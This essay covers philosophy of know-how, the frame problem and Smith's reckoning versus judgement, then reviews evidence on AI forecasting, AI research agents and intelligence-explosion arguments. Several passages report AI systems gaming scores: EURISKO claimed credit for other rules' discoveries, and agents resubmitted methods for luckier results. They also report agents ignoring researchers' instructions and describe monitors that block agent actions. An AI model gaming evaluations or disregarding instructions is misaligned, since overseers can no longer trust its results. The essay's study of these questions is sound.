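The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle extended the regress to everything people do intelligently. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he attacked the "intellectualist legend", his name for the idea that acting intelligently means considering some truth about what to do and then acting on it. Ryle pointed out that considering a truth is also something people do well or badly. If doing it well required an earlier act of considering, that act would require another, and so on, so nobody could ever begin.

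He also argued that telling a stupid chess player truths, whatever they were, would not immediately make him a clever one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes another of his cases, adapted from Lewis Carroll. Suppose a student accepts that all mammals breathe air and that whales are mammals, but doesn't see that whales breathe air. His teacher adds that if the first two statements are true, then whales breathe air. The student accepts this third statement too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. More statements will not help him, because he has to be able to reason from the ones he has.

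The best reply to Ryle is that people can act on a truth without first considering it. Someone who turns a doorknob to leave a room shows that she knows it opens the door, even if she is thinking about lunch. The philosopher Carl Ginet gave this example in 1975, and if he is right, the regress never starts. In *Knowing How* (2001), Stanley and Williamson went further and argued that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their account, a woman knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim.

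An obvious objection to this is that a beginner can know such a fact and still be unable to swim. An instructor might point to a swimmer and tell her, truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." Stanley and Williamson answer that to know how to swim, she must know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which is roughly how a swimmer thinks of the stroke while using it. Some critics find this obscure, and others suspect that it brings in know-how under another name. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, says that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their view seriously.

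Stanley later tried to answer the objection without practical modes. He suggested that the beginner has learned only how she could swim after training, but she needs to know how she can swim in her present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample: Mary, a skilled swimmer, wakes up one day having forgotten how to swim, though her body is as capable as ever. She watches a recording of herself swimming and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown.

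Carlotta Pavese has tried to make practical modes less mysterious by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a system can already carry out. On her account, representing a task practically means having such instructions and being able to execute all of them. This does not rule out know-how in machines, and a robot with a working program for climbing stairs seems to meet her condition.

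The philosopher Julia Tanney thinks that both sides misread Ryle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, she describes her puppy, which has learned to sit on command. Saying that he knows how to sit when told to means the same as saying that he knows he should. Nobody would conclude that the dog has two kinds of knowledge, or that he has grasped a proposition. She thinks Ryle was attacking the idea that intelligence requires grasping truths, and that philosophers who restate his argument in terms of mental states with contents have already assumed what he denied.

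Even if Ginet is right about the door, choosing among things one knows can take intelligence. The doctor knows that she should not start a risky treatment before the result comes back, and that she should not delay when a patient's nerves are in danger. Both are good advice, but knowing both does not settle which to follow today. Brian Weatherson revived the regress with cases like this. Supporters of the factual account can say that the right piece of advice is triggered without any further act of intelligence. Tanney objects that this leaves the success unexplained. The word "triggered" explains very little, but a detailed account of the mechanism might explain a good deal.

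Stanley and Williamson's account also supports the knowledge view less than it seems to. If they are right, know-how is knowledge of facts, but people cannot get it by reading a statement of those facts, so a machine could store every swimming manual and still not know how to swim.

### Which facts matter now?

The doctor already had the two pieces of advice in mind. She also knew many irrelevant facts, such as the capital of Peru and the price of her shoes, but she didn't have to set them aside before thinking about her patient's wrist. AI researchers found it surprisingly hard to build a machine that could do the same.

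AI researchers first met this difficulty in a narrow form. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described programs that plan by logic, using statements about what each action changes. Such a program also needs statements about what each action leaves unchanged. Painting a block, for example, changes its colour but not its position. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that could take almost 100,000 statements, nearly all too obvious for anyone to think of including. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Logicians have since largely solved it with a default rule that things stay as they are unless the program has information that something changes them.

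Philosophers use the same name for the larger problem of how a reasoner can tell which of countless facts matter now. Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

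Its designers therefore build a second robot that works out the side effects of whatever it plans to do. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The designers teach a third robot to tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room doing nothing. When they shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of side effects it has found irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

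The third robot fails because it has to consider each fact before it can dismiss it. A rule against considering the colour of walls would have helped here, but it would be a bad rule in a building where red walls mark the fuel store.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this kind of difficulty central to his case against rule-based AI. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he used the example of betting on horses. A gambler usually looks at a horse's age, past races and jockey, but the result may occasionally depend on the horse's allergy to a plant near the track, or on a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A programmer could add a rule about allergies, but would then need further rules for when to apply it, and for recognising the situations those rules describe. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they start from within a situation, with bodies, skills and purposes,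 rather than from a list of neutral facts, so what matters stands out to them.

The history of rule-based AI mostly supports him. The program that diagnosed measles in a rusty car could not determine when its rules applied. Hauser's review *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that might recommend boiling a kidney to cure an infection. Boiling would cure the infection but kill the patient. A programmer can add a rule against boiling organs, but that prevents only this one mistake.

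Dreyfus was less successful with chess. He was sceptical about chess programs, and one of them, Mac Hack, beat him in 1967. Chess was probably easier for computers than he expected because its rules settle in advance everything that can matter to a move.

### Machines that do not consult rules

In 1950 Turing had already considered the argument that people are not machines, because machines follow rules and no book of rules can tell people what to do in every situation. A driver may know that red means stop and green means go, and then meet a faulty traffic light that shows both. Turing answered that this argument confuses rules of conduct, which people can consult and obey, with laws of behaviour, which describe what a body does whether or not anyone knows them. A person without a complete set of rules of conduct may still behave entirely according to laws of behaviour.

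Neural networks make his distinction easier to see. When a computer runs a language model, it follows instructions to multiply and add numbers, and none of these instructions is about lead or bombs. As the network processes each word, a part of it called attention scores the other words it has processed by how much they should affect the result. Nobody writes rules for these scores, because training adjusts the numbers that produce them. If the passage describes a bomb on the wagon, the model can therefore give "bomb" a lot of weight when it reaches the words about the robot starting to pull. It scores every word in the passage, as Dennett's third robot would, but in parallel and very fast, much as Good thought the brain must test many memories at once.

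So the regress that was a problem for Cyc does not affect a neural network in the same way. A current model would very likely warn the robot about the bomb. That would prove little by itself, since Dennett's story is well known and was probably in the model's training data.

A network can avoid the regress and still judge badly. Dreyfus accepted in 1992 that networks escape his objection to rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body. A network can learn a pattern that holds in its training data but has nothing to do with the task. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied a network they had trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They found that such a network could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, and it seems to have used this because pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than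 at another. No doctor would mistake a hospital's equipment for a symptom of pneumonia. Experiments, rather than the regress argument, can show whether networks need bodies to avoid such mistakes or only more varied data.

### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto who died in 2025, thought neural networks had solved some problems of rule-based AI but still could not judge. Krishnan (2020) places him in a tradition that includes Dreyfus and the philosopher John Haugeland, who interpreted computing through the work of Martin Heidegger. Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes reckoning from judgement. In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he described reckoning as the calculative rationality that computers excel at, and he counted what neural networks do as reckoning.

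Smith thought that rule-based AI failed because it assumed a world already divided into neat objects with definite properties. He compared the real world to a group of islands, whose number depends on how small an outcrop one chooses to count. Neural networks do better, in his view, because they start from masses of fine detail rather than ready-made objects. But a reckoning system still doesn't understand what its representations are about. A system that judges knows that appearance and reality can differ, and it cares about the difference. When its representations disagree with the world, it accepts that the representations must change. Wilson (2019), in a review also called *The promise of artificial intelligence*, quotes Smith's description of systems that would "go to bat for the truth" and reject what is false.

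His best example concerns a USB stick. A user tells her computer to copy a file to the stick in slot A, and the computer does so. If a trickster had swapped her stick for his own just before the copying started, the computer would have copied the file to his. This suggests that the computer was not dealing with her particular stick, though it might seem to have been.

Smith's complaint is that the computer has no means of understanding that anything is different, not that the trick works, since it might also work on a person. The computer deals with whatever fits the description "the stick in slot A", and both sticks fit it. But the user means her own stick, which is now in the trickster's pocket. While the file is copying, there may be no physical difference for the computer to detect, so better sensors would not help. To think of the missing stick, a system has to represent something that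 is no longer affecting it. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) explains that this is why Smith thought it was not enough to put a machine in close contact with its surroundings.

Many sticks have serial numbers, so a computer could refuse to write to the wrong one. But a serial number is only another description, and the trickster could copy it. People also recognise things by their features, and a well-made forgery will deceive them too. People are supposed to differ from computers in how they respond afterwards. When the user finds strange files on the stick, she realises that it was never hers, decides that her earlier belief was false and asks who has been near her desk.

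A program could do a good deal of this. It could keep a record of the stick as a single thing with a history, treat the serial number as evidence that could be wrong, notice that the files have changed, and conclude that it wrote to the wrong stick an hour ago. Smith would presumably say that the program still did not care. Keer, who admires the book, says she can't always tell whether he is describing a definite mechanism or leaving one for a future theory to supply. This matters to the question of whether a machine could judge, because the distinction between an object and its description is definite enough for an engineer to work on, but it is hard to say what to build to make a system care.

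Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had begun to wrestle with what constructing judgement would involve. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2026) thinks this still holds. She adds that language models receive the world "on a silver platter", because the people who wrote their training text had already divided it into objects and kinds. That is true, but children also receive most of their concepts from other people. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra had to work out for itself what the objects were and how they behaved, though these games are much tidier than the world and so are only weak evidence against her.

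### Imitating judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models produce the wording of judgements without judging. They describe a model's output as a random walk, in which the model moves from one word to another according to learned probabilities and nothing in the process distinguishes true continuations from false ones. On this account, a false statement is not a malfunction, because the model produces it in the same way as a true one.

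They divide human judgement into seven stages and say that language models lack the real thing at every one.

- Grounding: people start from what they perceive, and models start from text.
- Parsing: people take in a situation, and models cut strings into pieces.
- Experience: people remember events, and models store associations between words.
- Motivation: people have goals and feelings, and models have none.
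- Causality: people reason about causes, and models rely on correlations.
- Metacognition: people notice that they are unsure and can decline to judge, while a model has to produce something.
- Value: people's judgements express what they care about and have consequences for them.

Describing a language model as a random walk doesn't explain how it arrives at the probability of each next word. That probability depends on the whole text so far, not just the last word. A model has no room to store separate probabilities for every possible text, just as it has no room for Block's table of conversations, so it has to compute them. If the best way to predict the end of a story about a wagon is to keep track of where the bomb is, a model might learn to do that. We could also describe a person dictating a letter as a random walk, and this wouldn't tell us whether she was thinking.

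Some of the seven claims are also easier to test than others. We can observe whether models reason about unfamiliar causes or can tell when they are likely to be wrong, and the results could change with the next model. It is harder to test whether anything matters to them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not treat the claims so differently. They hold that the gap would remain even if a model's answers were accurate and its confidence matched its accuracy.

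This protects their conclusion from being refuted by good test results, but it also limits what follows from it. If a model can lack judgement in their sense and still be right every time, then lacking judgement does not prevent it from surpassing people at finding right answers. Their main worry is that a user who reads a fluent answer may feel that she knows something without having weighed any evidence. That danger is real, but it would be just as great if the model did judge, just as a patient who does whatever her doctor tells her has not weighed the evidence herself.

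### Does a good judge have to care?

Smith's idea of judgement combines several things that might exist separately. One of them, correcting one's representations when the world contradicts them, clearly improves performance. A doctor who keeps her diagnosis when the blood test contradicts it will treat the wrong disease. But a machine can make such corrections without caring about anything. Weather forecasting systems update their estimates of the atmosphere several times a day, weighing them against new measurements. They also reject a measurement that differs too much from the estimate, because a faulty instrument is the likelier explanation. Smith would call this reckoning, because the system works in a narrow field, people chose its standards and it doesn't care about the weather, but its forecasts are still useful.

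It is harder to say whether caring itself would make a machine perform better. The best reason to think it would is that instructions rarely cover everything that matters. A doctor who cares whether her patient recovers may ask about his window frames even though no checklist tells her to, while one who cares only about completing the checklist will not. Lenat's program EURISKO was guided only by a score, and one of its rules assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries, which would have seemed pointless to a mathematician who wanted to know about numbers.

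This shows that a machine needs aims beyond an easily cheated score, but not that it must feel anything about them. A developer might get the same breadth by training a system on the eventual outcomes of many varied cases, including some where the checklist misleads. Smith could reply that no training will cover every case, and that only a system with something at stake will notice what its training left out. He may be right, but people with much at stake also overlook things, often because of strong feelings. Smith allowed for this by calling judgement dispassionate as well as committed. Hauser would have liked him to say more about people who lack judgement, such as those who hold racist beliefs. They have bodies and purposes and care intensely, but their picture of the world is still badly wrong.

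So commitment does not guarantee good judgement, and neither Smith nor Mitchell shows that good performance requires commitment. They have a stronger case about what counts as understanding. It may be odd to say that a system understands what a death is if no death could matter to it, even if it accurately predicts who will die. On that view, a machine might diagnose and treat patients better than any doctor without understanding diagnosis or treatment in Smith's full sense.

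### Decisions that computers should not make

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum objected to letting computers make certain decisions, even if they could make them well. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's remarks into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs would treat patients.

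*Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) reports a question from McCarthy, "What do judges know that we cannot tell a computer?" McCarthy answered that there is nothing judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and he thought it proper to work towards machines that decide legal cases. His position is close to the knowledge view, applied to courts.

Weizenbaum gave two answers. The first was that people understand each other partly through having bodies, growing up in families and facing death, and that nobody can put all of this into words for a machine. Like Dreyfus's claim, this is about what computers can do. His second answer was that the limits on their use depend on what they ought to do, whatever they are capable of. He granted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in court, but thought they would do so on grounds that no one should be willing to accept.

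If a machine set prison sentences that led to less crime and fewer injustices than any human judge's, a man sentenced to five years could still ask who had decided this and who would answer for a mistake. On Weizenbaum's view, he is entitled to an answer from a person. Others will think that his strongest claim is to the correct sentence, and that a tired judge who gives sincere reasons may serve him worse. Settling this requires a moral argument about what people owe each other, which Kant's regress and the frame problem don't provide.

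If Weizenbaum is right, a machine should not serve as a judge, however good its decisions are. But we couldn't infer anything about its intelligence from that. Similarly, a professor who knows more constitutional law than anyone in parliament still can't pass a statute, because she hasn't been elected.

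## How well do AI systems judge what is true and what is worth doing?

Researchers can test how well a machine decides a case, whether or not anyone should let it. A doctor, for example, has to weigh an ambiguous blood test, choose which of several possible diagnoses to investigate, and notice when the evidence no longer supports her diagnosis. Forecasting tournaments test whether AI systems can weigh uncertain evidence. Other experiments test whether they choose good research ideas and can tell when their own results are not good enough. None of these tests would satisfy Smith, because a system could pass them all without caring about anything.

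### Forecasting

Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won its seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the contest had hundreds of entrants, and that other AI systems came second and fifth while people came third and fourth. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* reports that one question was whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. The answer was not yet known, so the AI systems could not have memorised it, as with an open problem in mathematics.

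Metaculus rewards forecasters for being more accurate than the others. On a yes-or-no question, the score at any moment is roughly 100 × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened and *q* is a kind of average of what everyone else gave. When the others say 50 per cent, a forecaster who says 80 per cent gains 47 points if the event happens and loses 92 if it doesn't, so confidence raises the expected score only when the evidence justifies it. Metaculus averages the score over the time a question is open, which favours forecasters who update often.

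A machine can answer every question and update its answers daily, while most people skip some. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so most of the people it beat had answered far fewer. This advantage can't explain first place in September, because the winner also beat the most diligent people. Luck might explain part of that win. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the spring Cup had only about fifty questions, and people took the first two places. The AI company Preseen came third in spring but missed the top five in September.

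Larger comparisons have been less favourable to machines. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Metaculus reports that the professionals were still ahead in its next bot tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, the people with the best records, on its test, ForecastBench. The AI company Lightning Rod reports that the typical superforecaster still ranked first, with a score of 69.3, but that several AI systems were within the margin of error. The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters had answered a different set of questions in 2024. These results suggest that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

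One of Preseen's developers also turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months by betting on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is impressive, but it may be partly luck, since many people bet on Kalshi and newspapers write about the ones who get rich.

### Better judgement or more research?

In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that AI systems generally have worse judgement than people, and lack the feel for how things tend to go that people get from living. But he now thinks this matters less than he used to believe, because human forecasters often rely on judgement when a proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour an analysis that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

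If he is right, a machine can make up for weak judgement with more knowledge, at least in forecasting. Someone who has followed politics for decades may sense that a government is in trouble, while a machine can look up what happened to two hundred governments in a similar position. But it still needs judgement to decide which governments were in a similar position, however much it has read about them. Astral Codex Ten asked a system made by the company FutureSearch whether a new project would halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. The system put the chance at 7 per cent, partly because fifty years of work on cold vaccines had failed. It could instead have compared the project with the Covid vaccines, which took less than a year to develop.

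Most forecasting questions are also about what will happen, not what will happen if someone makes a particular choice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told the blog that AI systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. Success in the Metaculus Cup is therefore better evidence that a system can judge what is true than that it can judge what to do.

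### Ideas that sounded better than they were

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from 49 specialists in language processing. A panel of 79 specialists, who did not know where the ideas came from, rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

An idea can sound novel but produce nothing useful, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers wrote 181 blind reviews. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

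| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance.

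Before the experiments, reviewers usually assumed that a proposed method would work. Afterwards they saw that it often barely improved on simpler methods, and they noticed missing comparisons and high costs. The model also tended to propose large studies with native speakers or other experts, which impressed reviewers but were too expensive to run. The researchers replaced these studies with automatic tests in six of the AI projects, but leaving those six out did not change the result.

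The human experts also judged poorly. Those who preferred the AI ideas on paper were mostly wrong about how they would turn out, and scores from before and after the ideas were tried were only weakly related. Since the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, and all the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, the two studies show little about how well current systems choose ideas. They do show that you can't measure this by asking experts whether an idea sounds good.

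### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a newer model on whole research projects. They found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave the main question of each paper to an agent, a system that can run programs and use the web on its own. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computers for its experiments. Researchers from the two groups then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

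The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues had to fix only one fault in the software that ran the agents. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. But the team rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

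The paper that scored 2 was about whether developers can control a model's personality traits by adjusting its numerical settings. David Africa, who co-wrote the original paper, called the experiments "bizarre". The agent had picked five traits, such as cheerfulness, without a principled reason. It trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list, so the training could raise the score without changing the personality much. It used small training sets and hardly justified them. The agent conceded in its main result that, in a fair comparison, the new method was no better than an existing one, so Africa was unsure what problem it solved.

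The other paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data has made them unreliable. The agent tried a few signals from inside such a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no signal of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "proof by example". In his experience these signals don't work, so the agent was probably right to drop them, but it had no grounds for ruling out all the others. He thought the method the agent recommended was either identical to published work or a fraction of it. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

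The agents failed despite starting with hypotheses that the authors thought were reasonable and much like their own. They gave up the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction in the remaining 110. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

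The agents' reviewing system, a separate copy that was given only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the same faults as the human experts, and used the same word, "hand-picked", for the choice of traits. Its verdict was correct, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again.

We can't tell how good that verdict was, because a system that rejects everything would also have rejected these two papers. The verdict was somewhat lenient, mostly recommending a weak rejection. The AI reviewer may also have had trouble ranking the faults. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers concentrate too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts, and uses this to argue for comparing people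 and models more systematically.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Some of the researchers who led the project acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. The researchers also required each agent to produce a paper, whereas a person might have abandoned the project. But when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the failures recurred. That agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. Neither experiment included GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

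### The same model with a score to improve

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also used Claude Opus 4.8 and got much better results. They asked it to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, such as deceiving people or agreeing with whatever a user believes. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

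Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests for each behaviour. For each test, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. They then took the geometric mean of these figures, so a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third scored zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

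For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not see how their ideas scored and then improve them. On three of the behaviours, no human idea scored above zero after the check for damage. A researcher who had seen such a result would probably have changed something and tried again, as the agents did. The AI figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by luck, the best score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Luck cannot explain the whole result, though, because for all ten behaviours the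 leading methods also improved the models on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Choosing a good starting point seems to matter little when an agent can try something else half an hour later, whereas in most research a bad choice wastes months.

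Agents can also exploit a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier result. For work without a good score, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems could produce convincing safety research with serious errors that neither they nor people notice.

### Who chooses at the AI companies?

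The companies that make the leading models say they still leave the most important choices to people. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also says that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its researchers, though Jungco explains that this doesn't measure how much the agents achieved.

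Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the next level, the system would also identify the problem and decide what work was needed. Anthropic says that Claude has not reached that level in any area it measured. The company based these figures on internal records, which its own models rated.

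Anthropic reports that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions in August, and that about 50 cases a week go to people for review. These figures come from safety checks, so they don't measure how often a researcher has to stop an agent from pursuing a bad idea.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked unusually closely at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

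Even if the companies' statements about who makes decisions are accurate, they don't show who would decide best. A company might keep people in charge because its models choose badly, or because it does not want to hand over control to a model that chooses well.

### Missing judgement, missing knowledge or too little feedback?

Claude Opus 4.8 did well when it had a score to improve and badly when it had to decide for itself what a good answer would be. The simplest explanation is that it has had too little feedback on open questions, since nobody can tell within half an hour whether, for example, a research programme was worth starting. Forecasting systems get plenty of feedback because their developers can give a system only the data available on some past date, ask about an event that has since happened, and repeat this with different instructions. A person can't forget the outcome and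 try again. Proof checkers also provide plenty of feedback in mathematics.

But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also got feedback, including many negative reviews, and used it poorly. If feedback is the answer, a model probably needs it during training, over many complete projects, to learn when a negative review means it should start again.

The agents may instead have lacked knowledge that researchers rarely write down. Supervisors tell their students which shortcuts will ruin a paper, and researchers learn from failed projects that they never publish. The agents also seemed not to know how much they could do in an hour, perhaps because they had learned from text by people, who work much more slowly. However, the agents' own reviews mentioned several of the worst faults, so they knew enough to recognise those. They also ignored instructions from Kirgis and colleagues about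 how long to explore.

The researchers disagree about whether this shows that the agents lacked judgement. Some blame a lack of creativity or a tendency to stick to an early conclusion.

An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could collect unpublished questions and divide them at random among four groups of agents built on the same model. One group would get no help. Another would get a handbook in which experienced researchers had written down everything they could about good and bad projects in their field, including their own failures, but nothing about the question at hand. A third would first train on hundreds of past projects and their outcomes. The fourth would get both. Reviewers would grade the agents' papers, mixed with some by humans, without knowing who wrote them.

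If a form of help raised the share of acceptable papers from 10 to 40 per cent, about 30 papers in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. At $3,000 each, 120 papers would cost $360,000 in model use, not counting training or the reviewers' time.

If the handbook closed most of the gap with the human papers, the agents had mainly lacked knowledge. If only the training helped, they had lacked feedback. To find out what they had learned from it, one could test the trained agents in another field, such as economics. If they had improved there too, that would suggest better judgement in general. Otherwise, they had more likely learned the customs of AI research.

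Another useful test would be to give capable scientists from other fields the handbook and the same six days. If they too relied on hand-picked examples and gave up good ideas after one weak test, these mistakes would be typical of newcomers, not of machines. If the scientists did well with the handbook and the agents did badly with it even after training, the agents would seem to lack something that neither the handbook nor the training had supplied. A supporter of the knowledge view could still reply that the scientists had brought unwritten knowledge from their own fields.

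## Does an intelligence explosion need imagination and judgement?

If AI agents can't tell which research is worth doing, people will have to keep deciding for them, which could slow or prevent the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. Good's argument avoids this difficulty because he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at everything, including judgement, so it can design better machines than they can. But machines will probably surpass people at some things long before they surpass them at everything. Whether an explosion could start before then depends on which abilities are needed to design machines.

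Suppose a researcher wants to improve a language model. She notices that training wastes effort on easy passages, and thinks of a way to skip them. She writes the program and tries it on a small model, where it helps a little. A full test on a large model would occupy thousands of processors for weeks, so she must first decide whether the gain is likely to carry over. She needs imagination to think of the method, knowledge and skill to write the program, and judgement to decide whether to run the full test. Such decisions determine how a lot of computing is used. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

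Design doesn't strictly require imagination or judgement, though. Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and argues that people should be able to do the same much faster. A machine that lacked both capacities could still find a better design if it could try enough changes and measure which ones helped. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so for an intelligence explosion the machine would need far fewer trials or far quicker ones.

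### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers restates Good's argument using three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
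4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He adds to every step the condition that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A war might stop them, or they might not want to create any.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how people first produce AI. Having babies produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce a genius. Similarly, copying a brain into a computer more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent. The designers of a learning program, however, can usually improve it or train it for longer. Chalmers therefore expects that AI produced by learning would soon lead to AI+.

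The third premise rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence will grow more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence will never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. The first gain is the same in both cases, so we could not tell from one successful step whether later gains would shrink.

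Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still finds the thesis plausible. He notes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person seems to have determined whether the result was a computer or nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing also knew far more mathematics than an average person and had chosen a fruitful problem, and other people were designing computers at about the same time.

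The thesis could also fail if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It needs only some capacity, perhaps programming ability, that lets systems with more of it create systems with even more. Other capacities will then grow too, to the extent that they correlate with the first. He suggests that intelligence, depending on how it is measured, might correlate well with the capacity to calculate and less well with wisdom.

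On this version, programming ability could grow explosively while judgement hardly improved. But if writing a better AI program requires judgement about which experiments to run, programming ability may not keep improving itself for long without that judgement.
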